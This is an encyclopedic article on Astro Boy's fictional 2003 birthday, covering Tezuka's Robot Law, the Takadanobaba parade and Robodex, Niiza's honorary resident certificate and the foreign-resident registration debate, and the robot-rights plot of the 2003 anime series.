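# Astro Boy's Birthday on 7 April 2003 and the 2003 Television Remake

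## Atom, Robot Law and the birth date Tezuka chose

Atom, known to English-speaking readers as Astro Boy, is the robot boy of Osamu Tezuka's manga *Tetsuwan Atomu* ("Mighty Atom"). In the story he comes into being on 7 April 2003, some fifty years after the manga began. On the actual day, costumed fans paraded through the Tokyo district of Takadanobaba. Fuji Television had started a new fifty-episode animated series the day before. The series dealt with how people should treat a machine that has feelings, a question the manga had raised from early on.

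### The manga and its origin story

Tezuka (1928–1989) trained as a physician but made his career in comics and animation. Tanaka (2010), in *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu*, credits him with more than 700 manga and discusses that work in the context of the American air raids on almost 100 Japanese cities when Tezuka was a teenager.

Atom first appeared in April 1951 as a supporting character in a serial in the monthly boys' magazine *Shōnen*. The serial, *Atom Taishi* ("Ambassador Atom"; some English accounts call it "Captain Atom"), was about a conflict between the people of Earth and a people from space. Its tone was very different from that of the later series. In the closing pages, according to Astro Boy Wiki's *Ambassador Atom*, Atom runs amok without his head. His maker, Dr Tenma, refuses to consider peace and turns to dust when his own men shoot him. The leader of the space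 people then gives Atom his head back.

Macdonald recounts in *Happy Birthday Astro* (2003) that readers liked the robot and that he became the main character of a renamed series in 1952. The new version was meant to have a robot who would cry, laugh and get angry for the sake of justice, instead of one whose head and arms came off easily. *Tetsuwan Atomu* ran in *Shōnen* from April 1952 to March 1968, and the publisher Akita Shoten later collected it in 23 volumes.

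In Atom's origin story, Dr Tenma heads Japan's Ministry of Science in a future where robots are everywhere. His son Tobio dies in a traffic accident, and Tenma has his staff build a robot in the boy's likeness. The robot consoles him for a while, but when Tenma sees that it will never grow up, he rejects it and sells it, and it ends up performing in a circus. Professor Ochanomizu, a kinder scientist, notices Atom there, gets him out and becomes his guardian. Ochanomizu also builds him a robot mother, father, sister and brother, and sends him to school with human children. The parents are younger than their son, which the first readers found funny.

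Tezuka did not treat any of this as fixed. Comics Review's *Osama Tezuka's Astro Boy volume 10* warns new readers that neither the stories nor their order is definitive, and the television versions changed the origin story again.

### A robot with *kokoro*

When Japan celebrated the birthday, Web Japan's *Happy Birthday Astro Boy!* (2003) described Atom as the "Robot with a Heart". The Japanese word behind such phrases is *kokoro*, which means both heart and mind. In these stories it means the capacity to feel and to decide for oneself. Atom has this capacity. He grieves and gets angry, and one of his seven powers is to tell whether a person is good or evil. His *kokoro* differs somewhat from a human's, though. In one set of panels, he prefers the shape of cubes to that of flowers.

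Because Atom is a manufactured object, Tenma can sell him and a circus owner can put him to work. Yet he has friends, goes to school and has opinions about right and wrong. Robots in the manga have won some rights, though Comics Review describes these as limited. In *The Meaning of Robots*, Okumura (2014) sees a contradiction between the robot's personhood and its legal and social status, and thinks that much of the drama in the series comes from it.

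Krebs (2006), in *On the Anticipation of Ethical Conflicts between Humans and Robots*, points out that Atom lives among ordinary people and that his powers come from technology, whereas those of most American superheroes come from magic. Tezuka drew Atom's electrical and mechanical insides and supplied scientific-sounding explanations. Atom is therefore recognizable as an engineered product, made by a government ministry, and it is natural to ask how the law applies to him.

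### Robot Law

In the manga, robots are subject to a set of rules called Robot Law. Tezuka's rules are more numerous and much more specific than the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American writer Isaac Asimov published in the 1940s. Under Asimov's laws, a robot may not harm a human, must obey humans unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two laws.

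English-language writers usually count ten robot laws. Robertson (2016), in *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, takes her wording from a 1977 publication on Mushi Production, Tezuka's animation studio, and from a translation by Frederik Schodt, who also translated the manga. Okumura describes a "Robot Act" of thirteen articles, but his version is less well sourced because he links to a Japanese web page for the text and cites no volume of the manga. The two lists only partly overlap, so his article numbers do not correspond to Robertson's law numbers. The rules below come from both lists and from Krebs, who also relies on Schodt.

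| Rule | Reported by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A robot must not injure or harm a human | Krebs | Protects humans |
| Robots exist to make humans happy (article 1) | Okumura | Puts robots at the service of humans |
| A robot must not leave the country without permission | Krebs, Okumura | Restricts robots |
| Male and female robots must never change roles (law 6) | Robertson | Restricts robots |
| A robot must not change its appearance or take on another identity without permission (law 7) | Robertson | Restricts robots |
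| All robots are free and have the right to live as equals, but only so far as this serves "the purpose" (article 11) | Okumura | Protects robots, on a condition |

Only the ban on harming humans has a close counterpart in Asimov. The travel and identity rules do little for anyone's physical safety and resemble the controls a state places on people whose movements it wants to track. Robertson focuses on the sixth and seventh laws, which she reads as a defence of conventional family life. She contrasts Asimov's abstract, universal laws with Tezuka's, which are written for a world where robots and humans live together in households with fixed roles for men and women. She also notices a gap between the two laws, since the seventh seems to allow a robot to change gender if somebody in authority agrees. Tezuka knew well that gender roles could change. He grew up in Takarazuka, a city famous for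 an all-female theatre company, and in 1953 he created *Princess Knight*, whose heroine grows up as a prince.

Article 11, the only rule in the table that protects robots, is weak because it makes their freedom and equality depend on usefulness. According to Okumura, a penalty clause follows it, under which a robot that leaves its country and acts without permission from the Ministry of Robots faces indefinite loss of its energy supply, or disassembly. For a being with *kokoro*, this amounts to a death sentence. Okumura concludes that the Robot Act was harsher than Asimov's laws, and the text he gives seems to support this.

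Asimov's laws are part of the design of a robot's brain, whereas Tezuka's Robot Law includes a penalty. Threatening punishment only works on someone who can disobey, so the authorities in Tezuka's world must expect some robots to understand the rule and break it anyway.

Atom breaks a robot law in a story that Krebs cites by its German title, *Die Geistermaschine* ("The Ghost Machine"). A criminal threatens Professor Ochanomizu, and Atom can save him only by going abroad, which the law forbids robots to do without permission. Atom leaves in secret rather than abandon the man who rescued him from the circus. This makes him an offender, although he has harmed no human and is trying to protect one. The law has no exception for rescue, so Atom has to rely on his own judgement. Krebs concludes from stories of this kind that a robot can become autonomous only by getting past rigid rules and central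 control.

The ban on violence can also backfire. In the 1965 Blue Knight story, a human schoolboy hits a robot classmate and dares him to hit back, knowing that Robot Law forbids it, as Astro Boy Online's *Volume 19* explains.

Most of the manga's robots have less freedom than Atom. Krebs describes them as neutral in their values and unable to defend themselves against misuse, because the laws constrain them even when they can see that an order is immoral. He finds exceptions in "The Greatest Robot on Earth", where robots refuse immoral orders. He also finds stories in which the law itself is challenged. In one, voters elect a robot president and a group of humans tries to seize power illegally. In another, "Mad Machine", a robot politician demands a day off work for robots, called Machine Day, and human opponents threaten to throw the country into chaos. The robots win both times. A third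 story explores equality through a human, a detective named Homespun, who undergoes one operation after another until he is largely a machine. He first resents this and later accepts it, which Krebs takes to mean that, for Tezuka, going from human to machine is not a change in kind.

Krebs concludes that Tezuka was an optimist about technology who saw the real conflicts as being between the people who develop robots and the people who use them. Krebs's own examples only partly support this. The humans who try to overthrow an elected robot object to robots as such, and the quarrel over Machine Day is about what robots may ask for. The Slings and Arrows' *Astro Boy Volume 19* gives a darker account, in which the laws protect humans and make slaves of robots. It also reports that in 1965 Tezuka came under pressure to make Atom angrier and less of a model child, to suit the times. He did so reluctantly,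 and his readers disliked the result as much as he did, so the optimism Krebs describes was partly what the audience wanted.

### Where the date comes from

The Japan Times' *Astro birthday boy is staging a comeback* (2003) attributes the date of 7 April 2003 to Tezuka himself, and other reports from that month agree. The reports are much less clear about when he chose it. Brooke (2003), in *Heart of Japanese Animation Beats in a Robot Boy*, wrote that Tezuka dreamed up the character in 1951 and gave him the date to make him seem futuristic, which suggests that he chose the birthday when he created the character. The Japan Times and Web Japan both put Atom's debut in 1952, apparently because they count from his own series and leave out *Ambassador Atom*. These years date the character rather than the choice of birthday, and none of the reports names the chapter, magazine issue or book in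 which Tezuka first gave the birthday.

The collected volumes don't reliably show when Atom's birth date first appeared. They open with "The Birth of Astro Boy", which Tezuka wrote in 1975 to make the collection easier to follow, while the first story, from 1951, is in volume 15. Tezuka and his editors arranged the chapters in the order they thought best, and he often redrew old pages or added new introductions. According to Astro Boy Wiki, he gave Atom his later, more familiar appearance when *Ambassador Atom* went into the collection. A reader who finds "7 April 2003" in a modern edition therefore cannot tell whether the date was printed in *Shōnen* in the early 1950s or Tezuka added it later. The original magazine issues could settle this, but without them the chapter and edition in which the date first appeared remain uncertain.

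Tezuka's reasons for choosing the date are also poorly documented. A post on an American message board, *Happy Birthday, Atom Boy!* (2003), claims that he explained the choice in interviews: 2003 was far enough away for the technology to exist, and near enough for children to imagine seeing it in their lifetimes. The post cites no interview, so this is hearsay. The dates do fit the second reason, since a ten-year-old reader in 1952 would have been about 61 on the birthday, though Tezuka himself had died fourteen years earlier.

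### The television versions of 1963 and 1980

The first animated series ran for 193 episodes on Fuji Television, from New Year's Day 1963 to the end of 1966. Web Japan puts its average viewership at 30 per cent. Japanese cartoons had been on television before, as Macdonald notes, but none had followed the same characters through an ongoing plot every week.

Tezuka Productions remade the series in colour for Nippon Television in 1980. The 52-episode remake set Atom against Atlas, a robot that a criminal builds from stolen copies of Atom's plans. It also changed how Atom becomes property. Tenma disowns him on the way to America, and the circus owner Hamegg tricks Atom into signing a contract that makes Hamegg his owner. Atom gets free when Kathy, who works for the circus, fakes his death and Hamegg tears up the contract.

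## The celebrations and civic honours of April 2003

Japanese viewers waited more than twenty years after the 1980 remake for another Atom series. Fuji Television scheduled the new one for the week of Atom's birthday, and by then fans, shopkeepers, robot makers and two city governments had made their own plans for the date.

### Takarazuka and Takadanobaba

The Tezuka museum in Takarazuka, the city where Tezuka grew up, closed for renovation at the end of January and planned to reopen on 1 March, more than a month before the birthday, with an exhibition about Atom, as Alexander reported in *Osamu Tezuka Memorial Hall Refurbishing*. By late April Web Japan was recommending the museum to foreign visitors.

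The parade in Takadanobaba took place on Sunday 6 April, a day early, so that people could come at the weekend. In the story, the laboratory that creates Atom is in this district. The Japan Times (2003) reported that 270 people dressed as Atom and other characters from the manga, and a brass band played "Happy Birthday". Kaeko Onishi, a 38-year-old housewife, came as Professor Ochanomizu, with a balloon for a nose and white cotton for hair. A girl who had greased her hair into Atom's points marched with her two grandfathers, one dressed as Ochanomizu and the other as Tezuka in his beret.

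Brooke, who covered the day for the New York Times, met another man playing Ochanomizu, a 72-year-old lawyer named Takao Imai, whose five-year-old grandson had just sung the Atom song at a rally before the parade. "We Japanese want to live alongside robots, that is why we love Astro Boy," Imai told him. Among the foreigners there, Dario Feltracco, an English teacher from Ontario, liked the serious themes, and Stephen Haley, an Australian artist who lived in the neighbourhood, praised the look of Japanese animation.

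Brooke saw the event as partly a neighbourhood occasion and partly a promotion. Mothers had sewn costumes for their babies, and Mikio Iida, one of the organisers, wanted more people to know that Atom came from Takadanobaba. But Iida also owned a pastry shop, which sold out of traditional cakes shaped like Atom's head.

Fuji Television broadcast the first episode on the day of the parade, and shops were selling Atom candy, tofu, toys and T-shirts. In Los Angeles, a two-month festival of screenings and exhibitions opened in Little Tokyo on the same Sunday, ahead of a planned American broadcast. Yoshihiro Shimizu, general manager of Tezuka Productions, told Brooke that Atom had stood for the dream of a better country in the ruins of 1951, and that he suited the public mood again now that people were tired of materialism and the economy was depressed. His account was also a sales pitch. Neither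 newspaper reported who paid for the parade, so it is hard to say how much of it would have happened without a series to launch.

In Tokyo, a few bars of the theme song also played whenever a train left Takadanobaba station. Brooke mentions fireworks, seminars, an exhibit in Parliament and a $1 million figure of Atom in diamonds and rubies at a department store. He gives no details of the Parliament exhibit. Protein's *Astro Boy's Birthday* (2003) values the jewelled figure at £500,000, which was well under $1 million at the time, and places it at a robot show in Yokohama. Brooke, who was reporting from Tokyo, is probably the better source. Fans abroad held smaller parties, and Boing Boing (2003) published a photograph of one in San Francisco.

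### Robodex 2003

The Yokohama show was Robodex 2003, an exhibition of robots meant to live and work among people. It ran from 3 to 6 April at the Pacifico Yokohama convention centre, according to Wireless Watch Japan's *ROBODEX 2003 Shows Humanoid Bots, Astro Boy* (2003). Web Japan gives the opening date as 4 April, but Komatsu's *Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology* (2004) describes a four-day event, which fits the earlier opening. Komatsu, writing for a government science-policy institute, counted about 80 models of robot and nearly 70,000 visitors. It was the third Robodex, and each had drawn more exhibitors than the last, including many companies and universities.

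At the Atom Dream Factory, in the middle of the hall, real industrial robots stood around a life-size Atom and acted out his birth. Astro Boy World's *Robodex 2003* (2008), a fan's account, describes a motorised figure that lay on an operating table and, every 30 minutes, sat up and raised an arm. It calls the figure strictly ornamental and very basic compared with the other robots on show. The crowds still loved it, and Tezuka's son Makoto shook its hand for the photographers.

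The working robots had more modest jobs than Atom's. One two-legged humanoid could break its fall when knocked over and get up without help. A home-guard robot recognised up to about ten people by the contours of their faces and reported emergencies while its owner was out. Another house-sitter, MARON-1, was about 30 centimetres wide and high, and its owner steered it by mobile phone. Honda brought a silver version of its humanoid ASIMO that walked twice as fast as the previous model. Wireless Watch Japan gives the speed of one of Honda's walking robots as 3 kilometres an hour, slower than most adults walk. ASIMO's battery lasted only about half an hour.

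According to Komatsu's figures, Japan was producing roughly ¥500 billion worth of robots a year, mostly for manufacturing, while home robots accounted for about ¥5 billion. The law required industrial robots to operate completely separately from people for safety. The Dream Factory machines around Atom's table therefore came from the part of the industry that made money, but they were also the robots least able to share a house or classroom with people.

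### Niiza's certificate and Shinjuku's envoy

On 7 April, two municipalities honoured Atom. Shinjuku Ward includes Takadanobaba, his birthplace in the story. Niiza, a commuter city in Saitama Prefecture about 20 minutes by train from the Tokyo hub of Ikebukuro, gave him a special resident certificate (*tokubetsu jūminhyō*) because Tezuka Productions has its production studio there, according to the city's municipal profile.

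The mayor, Kenji Suda, proposed making Atom a resident, and the president of Tezuka Productions, Takayuki Matsutani, gladly agreed, according to a Kyodo News report of 19 March translated in Crandall (2003), *Additional information on "Tama-Chan" and "Juuminhyou" Issue*. Suda said he would love the city to take after Atom and his 100,000 horsepower.

Niiza prepared a special form with Atom's face printed on it, as Alexander described in *Astro Boy A Japanese Citizen?*. The city listed his address as the studio's, 4-4-14 Nobidome, and named Professor Ochanomizu, his human guardian, as head of his household instead of his robot father. The city still includes the event in its official chronology, between the arrival of its 150,000th citizen and the adoption of a mascot.

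An ordinary resident record (*jūminhyō*) certifies where a person lives and who belongs to the household. Employers, banks, credit agencies, tax offices, the police and other government offices ask to see it, according to Arudou (2014) in *"Embedded Racism" in Japan's Official Registry Systems*. Without it, a person can have trouble getting a job, a bank account, a loan or welfare. Municipalities also use resident registration as a basis for the electoral roll, as Nihonmatsu City explains in *住所の異動届* (2025), a notice about changes of address.

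Atom's certificate did none of this. He could not have qualified for the real record anyway, because in 2003 a city compiled it from the family register, which covers Japanese citizens. Later writers sometimes confuse the certificate with the real record. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not* wrongly states that Atom was "officially entered into the legal registry" as a resident of Niiza. Atom did not become a Japanese citizen either, though the headline of Alexander's report asked whether he had.

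Shinjuku City's *鉄腕アトムのひみつ展* (2013), a newsletter announcing an exhibition on "the secrets of Atom", records that Atom became the ward's "future envoy" (*mirai tokushi*) on his birthday. The exhibition marked his tenth year in the post. An envoy need not live in the place he represents, so the title had no bearing on registration. It also suited Atom because the character had started out as Ambassador Atom.

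### A seal, a robot and the foreign residents

Niiza announced its plan during an argument about a certificate given to a seal. In February 2003 Nishi Ward in Yokohama had issued a special resident certificate to Tama-chan, a seal seen in a local river since the previous August. Edward Crandall, a foreign-born columnist for the *Saga Shimbun* newspaper, had kept quiet in January when a town in his prefecture made a guide dog an honorary citizen. But he objected to the seal's certificate in a column of 12 February. He granted that everyone understood it as a joke, but wrote that foreigners found it hard to laugh when the law barred them from having a certificate themselves.

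Later that month, campaigners dressed as the animal, held a party on a riverbank in Yokohama and asked the ward to register foreign residents as it registered Japanese ones. One of them was Debito Arudou, an American-born activist who had become a Japanese citizen. When he read about Niiza's plan in March, he complained that a cartoon character was now getting a certificate as well, while foreigners still were not.

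The exclusion came from the way Japan kept its records. Chapman (2011), in *No More 'Aliens'*, describes three registers. Japanese nationals appeared on the family register (*koseki*), which determines legal status as Japanese, and on the resident register, which records addresses. Foreigners appeared only on an alien register, under a different system. An official at Saga City Hall told Crandall that since foreigners had no family register, the city had nothing to base their resident records on. Crandall answered that a resident record is supposed to show where someone lives, which has nothing to do with nationality.

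This caused practical trouble for families of mixed nationality. Chapman quotes a Chinese mother whose children's school would not accept her as their real mother because she was missing from the family register, and an American man whose daughter was officially the head of a household before she was old enough for school. Arudou reproduces his own family's resident record from 1997, when he was still a foreign national. The table of household members lists his wife and two daughters, but he appears only in a remark that a clerk added by hand at his special request. In 2003, by contrast, Niiza named a fictional professor as the head of Atom's household.

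Nishi Ward replied to the campaigners on 31 March, a week before Atom's birthday. The head of the ward office wrote that the seal's certificate was not issued under the Basic Resident Registration Law, the national law on resident records. The ward had wanted a mascot for a project to clean up the Katabira River and a "sales ambassador" for the area. It could not add foreigners to the real register, because the Diet, Japan's parliament, makes that law.

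Good evidence supports this reply. Arudou himself later called such certificates, including Atom's, "publicity stunts", and listed others for the cartoon boy Crayon Shin-chan, a sea otter and some household dogs. Tokyo's Toshima Ward sold them to anyone who wanted one, which suggests that they conferred no legal status. In its press release *「魔法使いサリー」「バビル2世」「仮面の忍者赤影」の主人公が特別住民に！* (2012), the ward offered special resident certificates for three manga heroes at 400 yen each, with a plastic folder. Part of the proceeds went to areas hit by the 2011 earthquake.

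The publicity defence largely missed the campaigners' objection, however. They objected that officials were handing out, for fun, imitations of a document that their taxpaying neighbours could not have, not that a seal or a robot had gained any rights. The ward office partly agreed with them, since it conceded in the same letter that the registration system might become a big problem as Japan grew more international. Niiza, like Nishi Ward, could not put a foreign resident on the real register, even though it could invent a certificate for Atom.

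According to Funabashi City's *Changes to the Immigration Control Act and the Basic Resident Registration Law*, the law was amended on 15 July 2009 and the change took effect on 9 July 2012, a week after Toshima began selling its first certificates. Since then, foreign residents have had resident records, and a family of mixed nationality can appear together on one document. Chapman writes that the change did not affect special permanent residents, most of whom come from Korean families that have been in Japan for generations. He seems to be mistaken, because the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *A New Resident Registration System for Foreign Residents Will Begin July 2012* lists them among the people who would receive a record.

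The seal protests can hardly be credited with the reform. The amendment came six years later, and Funabashi says its purposes were convenience for foreign residents and simpler administration. It did not change the family register, which foreigners still cannot enter unless they naturalise. Chapman and Arudou both consider this the more important barrier, but Chapman welcomes the reform as a step forward, while Arudou dismisses it as cosmetic.

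The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson sees honours of this kind as confirmation that robots have "an avenue to citizenship". In a 2016 talk in Alaska, which McCoy (2016) reported in *Research*, she discussed Paro, a furry robot seal for hospital patients and the elderly. Paro received a family register in 2010 that listed its inventor, Takanori Shibata, as its father. Robertson contrasted this with the treatment of a Korean man who marries into a Japanese family, who gets only a note on the family's register. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, a review of her 2018 book, Shibe and Tebble report that she makes a similar case about Atom and the robot cat Doraemon. They accept that such rules give robots more civil rights than some humans, but criticise her for generalising about "the Japanese".

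Robertson is right that officials were quicker to accept imaginary residents than some real ones. The inference from this to robot rights is much weaker. Neither McCoy nor the reviewers name a right that Paro or Atom can exercise, and Atom has none. He cannot vote, claim welfare or open a bank account in Niiza. The same caution applies to the World Economic Forum's *This AI has officially been granted residence* (2017), which treats the decision by Tokyo's Shibuya Ward to grant residence to a chatbot called Mirai as part of a trend towards recognising artificial entities as residents or citizens. Mirai, which its makers programmed as a seven-year-old boy, could exchange text messages with people and touch up their selfies.

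## The 2003 series and its case for robot rights

Atom's certificate from Niiza gave him no rights. In the television series that began the day before his birthday, the characters spend most of the fifty episodes arguing about what rights a robot like him should have, and the argument ends in a war.

### Production and theme

Tezuka Productions made the 2003 series with Sony Pictures Entertainment Japan and had foreign buyers in mind early on. According to Astro Boy Wiki's *Astro Boy (2003)*, a 2001 trailer already had English dialogue and was meant to raise interest abroad. Each episode cost more than $250,000. The director, Kazuya Konaka, came from live-action film and had no animation experience, but he had directed a 1996 film of Tezuka's manga *Black Jack*.

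Konaka told Web Japan that the theme was the relationship between humans and robots. Atom struggles with being a robot, he said, and "humans have trouble deciding how to treat a robot with a heart". He said the American partners thought of Atom as the cheerful adventure hero of the black-and-white cartoon, had expected something lighter, and had doubts about so serious a story.

Americans also helped write the series. Tezuka Productions credits Marc Handler and Joe D'Ambrosia as story editors and lists several American scriptwriters alongside the Japanese ones. Handler's own episodes include the serious "Emily's Wish", in which anti-robot raiders capture a robot girl's parents, intending to take out their artificial brains and use them as labourers. Emily asks to become a fighting robot so that she can rescue them, and goes ahead even though Atom objects.

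In the 2003 series, robots are common but only carry out orders, and Atom is the first with *kokoro*. Dr Tenma shut him down and disappeared instead of selling him to a circus. Professor Ochanomizu, the new head of the Ministry of Science, finds the inert robot and switches him on. Some people admire Atom, while others fear him or want him destroyed.

### Five positions on robots with minds

Ochanomizu notices that robots are beginning to develop minds and concludes that they need rights like those of humans. He reasons that a being with *kokoro*, which can feel and choose, can be wronged whatever it is made of. But some robots with minds do not want freedom. In episode 10, robots abandoned on the seabed wait for a leader to give them a mission. Tenma poses as that leader and turns them against the city. Cornelius (2009), in *Astro Boy, Vol. 1*, found the ending a little discouraging because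 the robots go on to build a city in honour of Atom, their new idol.

Acetylene Lamp, a businessman and politician, holds that robots are tools and don't need hearts. The best argument for his view is that a robot with Atom's strength and a will of its own might decide to hurt people, as Atlas does in the series. A tycoon called Tokugawa commissions Tenma to recreate his dead son as Atlas, who inherits the boy's hatred of his father and destroys the company's headquarters. Pluto, a robot built only to fight, is evidence against Lamp's view. He grows fond of Atom's sister Uran and loses the will to fight, so his maker replaces him with a ruthless robot that has no *kokoro*.

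The writers later attribute Lamp's hatred to guilt over abandoning Friend, a robot who had saved his life. The guilt explains why Lamp holds his view so fiercely, but it doesn't answer the argument about safety. Someone without that guilt could have the same worry after seeing what Atlas did.

Tenma believes that robots will surpass humans as a species. He wants Atom to rule as king of the robots, with himself as their god, and he keeps sending dangerous opponents to make Atom stronger. Even if robots do surpass humans, it does not follow that they should rule. Tenma also shows little respect for the minds he admires, since he will not accept Atom's refusal.

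The Blue Knight wants robots to live apart from humans. He used to repair the fighters in an illegal arena run by a showman named Hamegg, where he saw the same robots repeatedly broken and mended, then thrown away. When he tried to free them, he was thrown into space. Shadow, a robot scientist built by Tenma, found him and turned him into a warrior. The Blue Knight argues from experience that humans have had many chances to treat robots decently and have not taken them.

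Atom thinks that humans and robots can be friends. He mostly argues by example, rescuing people who distrust him until some of them change their minds. His classmate Shibugaki, who learned from his father that robots are machines for human use, changes his mind after Atom tries to help him. Atom can only persuade people who get to know him this way, so his example can't protect robots from everyone else.

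### The positions in four episodes

Episode 15 shows what Lamp's policy would mean in practice. Kane, who leads a group opposed to intelligent robots, uses a machine to drain their intelligence. The robots keep repeating their basic programs, and the city falls into chaos. This only shows that thinking robots are useful, and usefulness is a poor basis for rights, as the conditional freedom in Tezuka's Robot Law showed. The better argument comes when the machine runs out of control and takes the mind of Kane's daughter. He sees his own child suffer what he did to the robots, and if it is a terrible loss for her, he needs to explain why it was not one for them.

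In episode 28, being useful does not protect robots. The robots who run a space power plant called Hydra do their work very well. A visiting company president tries to steal the plant's technology, sends its computer out of control, triggers the self-destruct system and escapes, planning to blame the robots. They have ten minutes before the plant destroys itself. Ochanomizu asks for a rescue team, but the authorities refuse because the victims are only robots. The workers, unaware of the refusal, wait for help. Atom flies out alone. A human crew could have expected a rescue, but the robots have to rely on Atom being willing and able to come.

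The choice is harder in episode 42. The Blue Knight has taken hundreds of enslaved robots to Steel Island, an artificial island in the Pacific. Lamp attacks the island with a weapon from Tenma and gets hold of the switch for a bomb that would destroy the robots. The Blue Knight is ready to kill him. If robots count as Ochanomizu says they do, killing Lamp would protect hundreds of lives, and many people would excuse it if those lives were human. Atom tries to save both sides. Lamp survives, and a few episodes later he is pushing for every intelligent robot to be destroyed. Atom may still be right to refuse to sacrifice one life to save many, but his refusal leaves the robots in danger.

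In episode 43, Klaus is a police robot who looks human and works undercover. His superiors plan to erase his memory before his next assignment. He has come to love living as a human, and one song in particular, so he tears out his transmitter and runs. This sets off a virus that will disable him. Atom and Delta, the captain of a robot police squad, go after him with the antidote. Even if it cures him, Klaus will still have no right to keep his memories. The people who plan to erase them are police officers reusing what they regard as equipment, rather than villains like Kane or Lamp.

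### From a fall on the stairs to Robotania

The war starts with an accident in a private house. Kipp, a gentle servant robot, works for Duke Red, a general who dislikes robots and decides to send him away. Red's daughter Ena, who loves Kipp, hurries to protest, trips and falls down the stairs. The butler thinks Kipp pushed her. While Ena is in a coma, the story spreads that a robot took revenge on a child, and the authorities order every robot of Kipp's model dismantled. Delta's squad has to drag away its fellow robots. The Blue Knight rescues them and announces that he is finished with humans.

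In episode 46 the Blue Knight founds Robotania in Antarctica. People take this for a rebellion, and Lamp pushes to dismantle all intelligent robots, including Atom and Uran. According to Astro Boy Wiki, the press demonises Ochanomizu for opposing the measure. Inspector Tawashi of the city police has orders to seize Atom, but Ochanomizu secretly lets Atom go so that he can reason with the Blue Knight. Ena wakes up and is horrified to learn what her fall has led to.

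In the next episode, Red leads the attack on Robotania. Ena and her friend Reno, a human boy raised by circus robots, try to catch up with him. Atom runs out of energy on the way and falls into a crevasse. Tenma pulls him out and offers him a new body and a kingdom of robots, but Atom refuses. Back in the city, workers are about to dismantle Uran. Red prepares to fire a satellite weapon that could obliterate Robotania.

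Atom and the Blue Knight prevent the destruction in episode 48. Ena reaches her father and tells him the truth, and Tawashi's team discovers that opponents of robots faked the film of the uprising. The hatred continues anyway. Kipp and other robots who want to live with humans help Atom persuade the Blue Knight to make peace. Robotania turns out to be a spaceship, and the Blue Knight and Shadow leave in it for the outer solar system with the remaining robots. Lamp fires a missile at the departing ship. Atom flies into the missile's path, and the explosion leaves him lifeless.

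Ochanomizu cannot repair Atom and has to turn to Tenma, who repairs him but rewrites his memory. When Atom wakes, he believes he is Tobio, Tenma's human son. The police had planned much the same treatment for Klaus, though Tenma does it out of grief. Atom's friends and Uran bring his memories back. Lamp, now wanted and abandoned by his corporate backers, attacks in an armed machine, loses to Atom and goes to prison.

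In the last episode, Tenma occupies the Ministry of Science and demands to see Atom alone. They meet in the plant for discarded robots, where years earlier Atom had become furious at the sight of the scrap and frightened his maker. Tenma explains why he abandoned Atom, asks him again to rule, and then tries to end his own life. Atom embraces and forgives him. Tenma breaks down and lets the police arrest him.

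### A war without a real crime

Because Kipp is innocent, the writers never have to decide what humans should do about a servant robot that really does push a child down the stairs. They could have made the case harder by having Kipp push Ena in anger. His guilt would still not have justified destroying every robot of his model, but viewers would have had to work out why for themselves. Naoki Urasawa's manga *Pluto*, another retelling begun in 2003, is bolder. According to Astro Boy Wiki, its counterpart to the Blue Knight has killed a human, and nobody can find a fault in his artificial intelligence.

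The false accusation does test whether a robot can get a fair hearing. Kipp was there when Ena fell, but only her word clears him. The authorities also condemn thousands of robots who were nowhere near the house. They would hardly condemn people for sharing an employer with a suspect. The hatred continues after the truth comes out, so the lie cannot have been its only cause.

The peace is less of a victory for coexistence than it looks, because Kipp and the others who stay already want to live with humans, while the robots who have given up on humans fly away. The humans never have to come to terms with their angriest critics. The Blue Knight gets roughly the country without humans that he asked for, though it is no longer on Earth. Lamp's missile also supports the Blue Knight's view that robots were unsafe near humans, even after they had agreed to leave.

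Robots come out of the war with a higher standing, which helps to ruin Lamp, but they don't seem to gain legal rights. Neither Tezuka Productions' synopsis nor Astro Boy Wiki's episode guide mentions a statute granting them. Nothing in the settlement would require anyone to rescue a crew like the Hydra's or stop the police from erasing another robot like Klaus. In the manga, legal change comes much earlier. According to Tezuka Productions' summary of the origin story, Ochanomizu's efforts win approval for robot rights, which frees Atom from the circus. The 2003 series leaves out the circus contract and relies on changes of heart instead.

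### Tezuka's own Blue Knight

Tezuka's Blue Knight story, which *Shōnen* serialised from October 1965 to March 1966, is harsher. According to Astro Boy Online, Dr Los builds a robot called Blue Bon and later a sister and brother for him, Maria and Tonto. Count Burg, a nobleman who despises robots, marries Maria. When she objects to him whipping the robot servants, he beats her too. When Tonto comes to rescue her, Burg smashes them both and leaves the pieces on Los's doorstep. Blue Bon becomes the Blue Knight and sets out to destroy Robot Law and found a nation where robots are free.

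Burg obtains the Blue Knight's sword and finds that it shocks some robots but not others. He claims that any robot who can hold it safely must be of the Blue Knight's kind and therefore dangerous. The police adopt this as a test, and robots who feel no shock go to the scrapyard. Ochanomizu calls the reasoning insane. As with Kipp's model in 2003, the authorities condemn robots for what they are, regardless of what they have done.

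Atom responds differently in the manga. His robot parents fail the test, so he takes them from the police by force and joins the rebels in the mountains of Japan. He still does not want to hurt humans needlessly, but after this injustice he supports a robot nation. In the 2003 series he never takes the Blue Knight's side against the humans and acts as a mediator to the end.

The robots win the battle, and the Blue Knight decides to execute his prisoners. Atom fights to stop him. When Los arrives to explain the past, the Blue Knight throws a spear at him, and Atom blocks it with his body and is destroyed. The Blue Knight is ashamed and makes peace. Burg then breaks free, grabs the spear and stabs the Blue Knight from behind, causing him to explode. The only justice comes from Ochanomizu, who punches Burg and hammers him into the ground with his enormous nose.

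A sequel ran from March to May 1966. Ochanomizu fails 23 times to repair Atom and asks Tenma for help. Tenma demands to own Atom again and to have Atom's robot family scrapped, and the parents agree for their son's sake. Tenma revives Atom, but with a changed personality. Atom refuses to call Tenma his father, throws both men out of the laboratory and sets off to free his family by force, while Tenma rejoices that he is on his way to conquering the world.

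The 2003 series reuses the manga's persecution of a whole class of robots, the robot state, Atom's sacrifice and Tenma's demand in return for the repair. But Atom gives his life for a human in the manga and for a shipload of robots in the remake. Burg's murder of the Blue Knight in the manga suggests that the robots were right to be afraid, whereas the Blue Knight escapes safely in the remake. Astro Boy Online calls this the happier ending, and it is happier for him, but it also spares the humans from having to live beside him.

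Other adaptations kept his death. In the 1960s television version he dies as he does in the manga, except that Atom loses only an arm. In a short film for a theatre in Kyoto Station, he dies holding up a collapsing building so that Atom can get the others out. Tezuka Productions describes the Atom of this film as rejecting war because he believes that humans will one day realise their mistakes, which is close to what Atom believes in the 2003 series.

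### Reception and the American version

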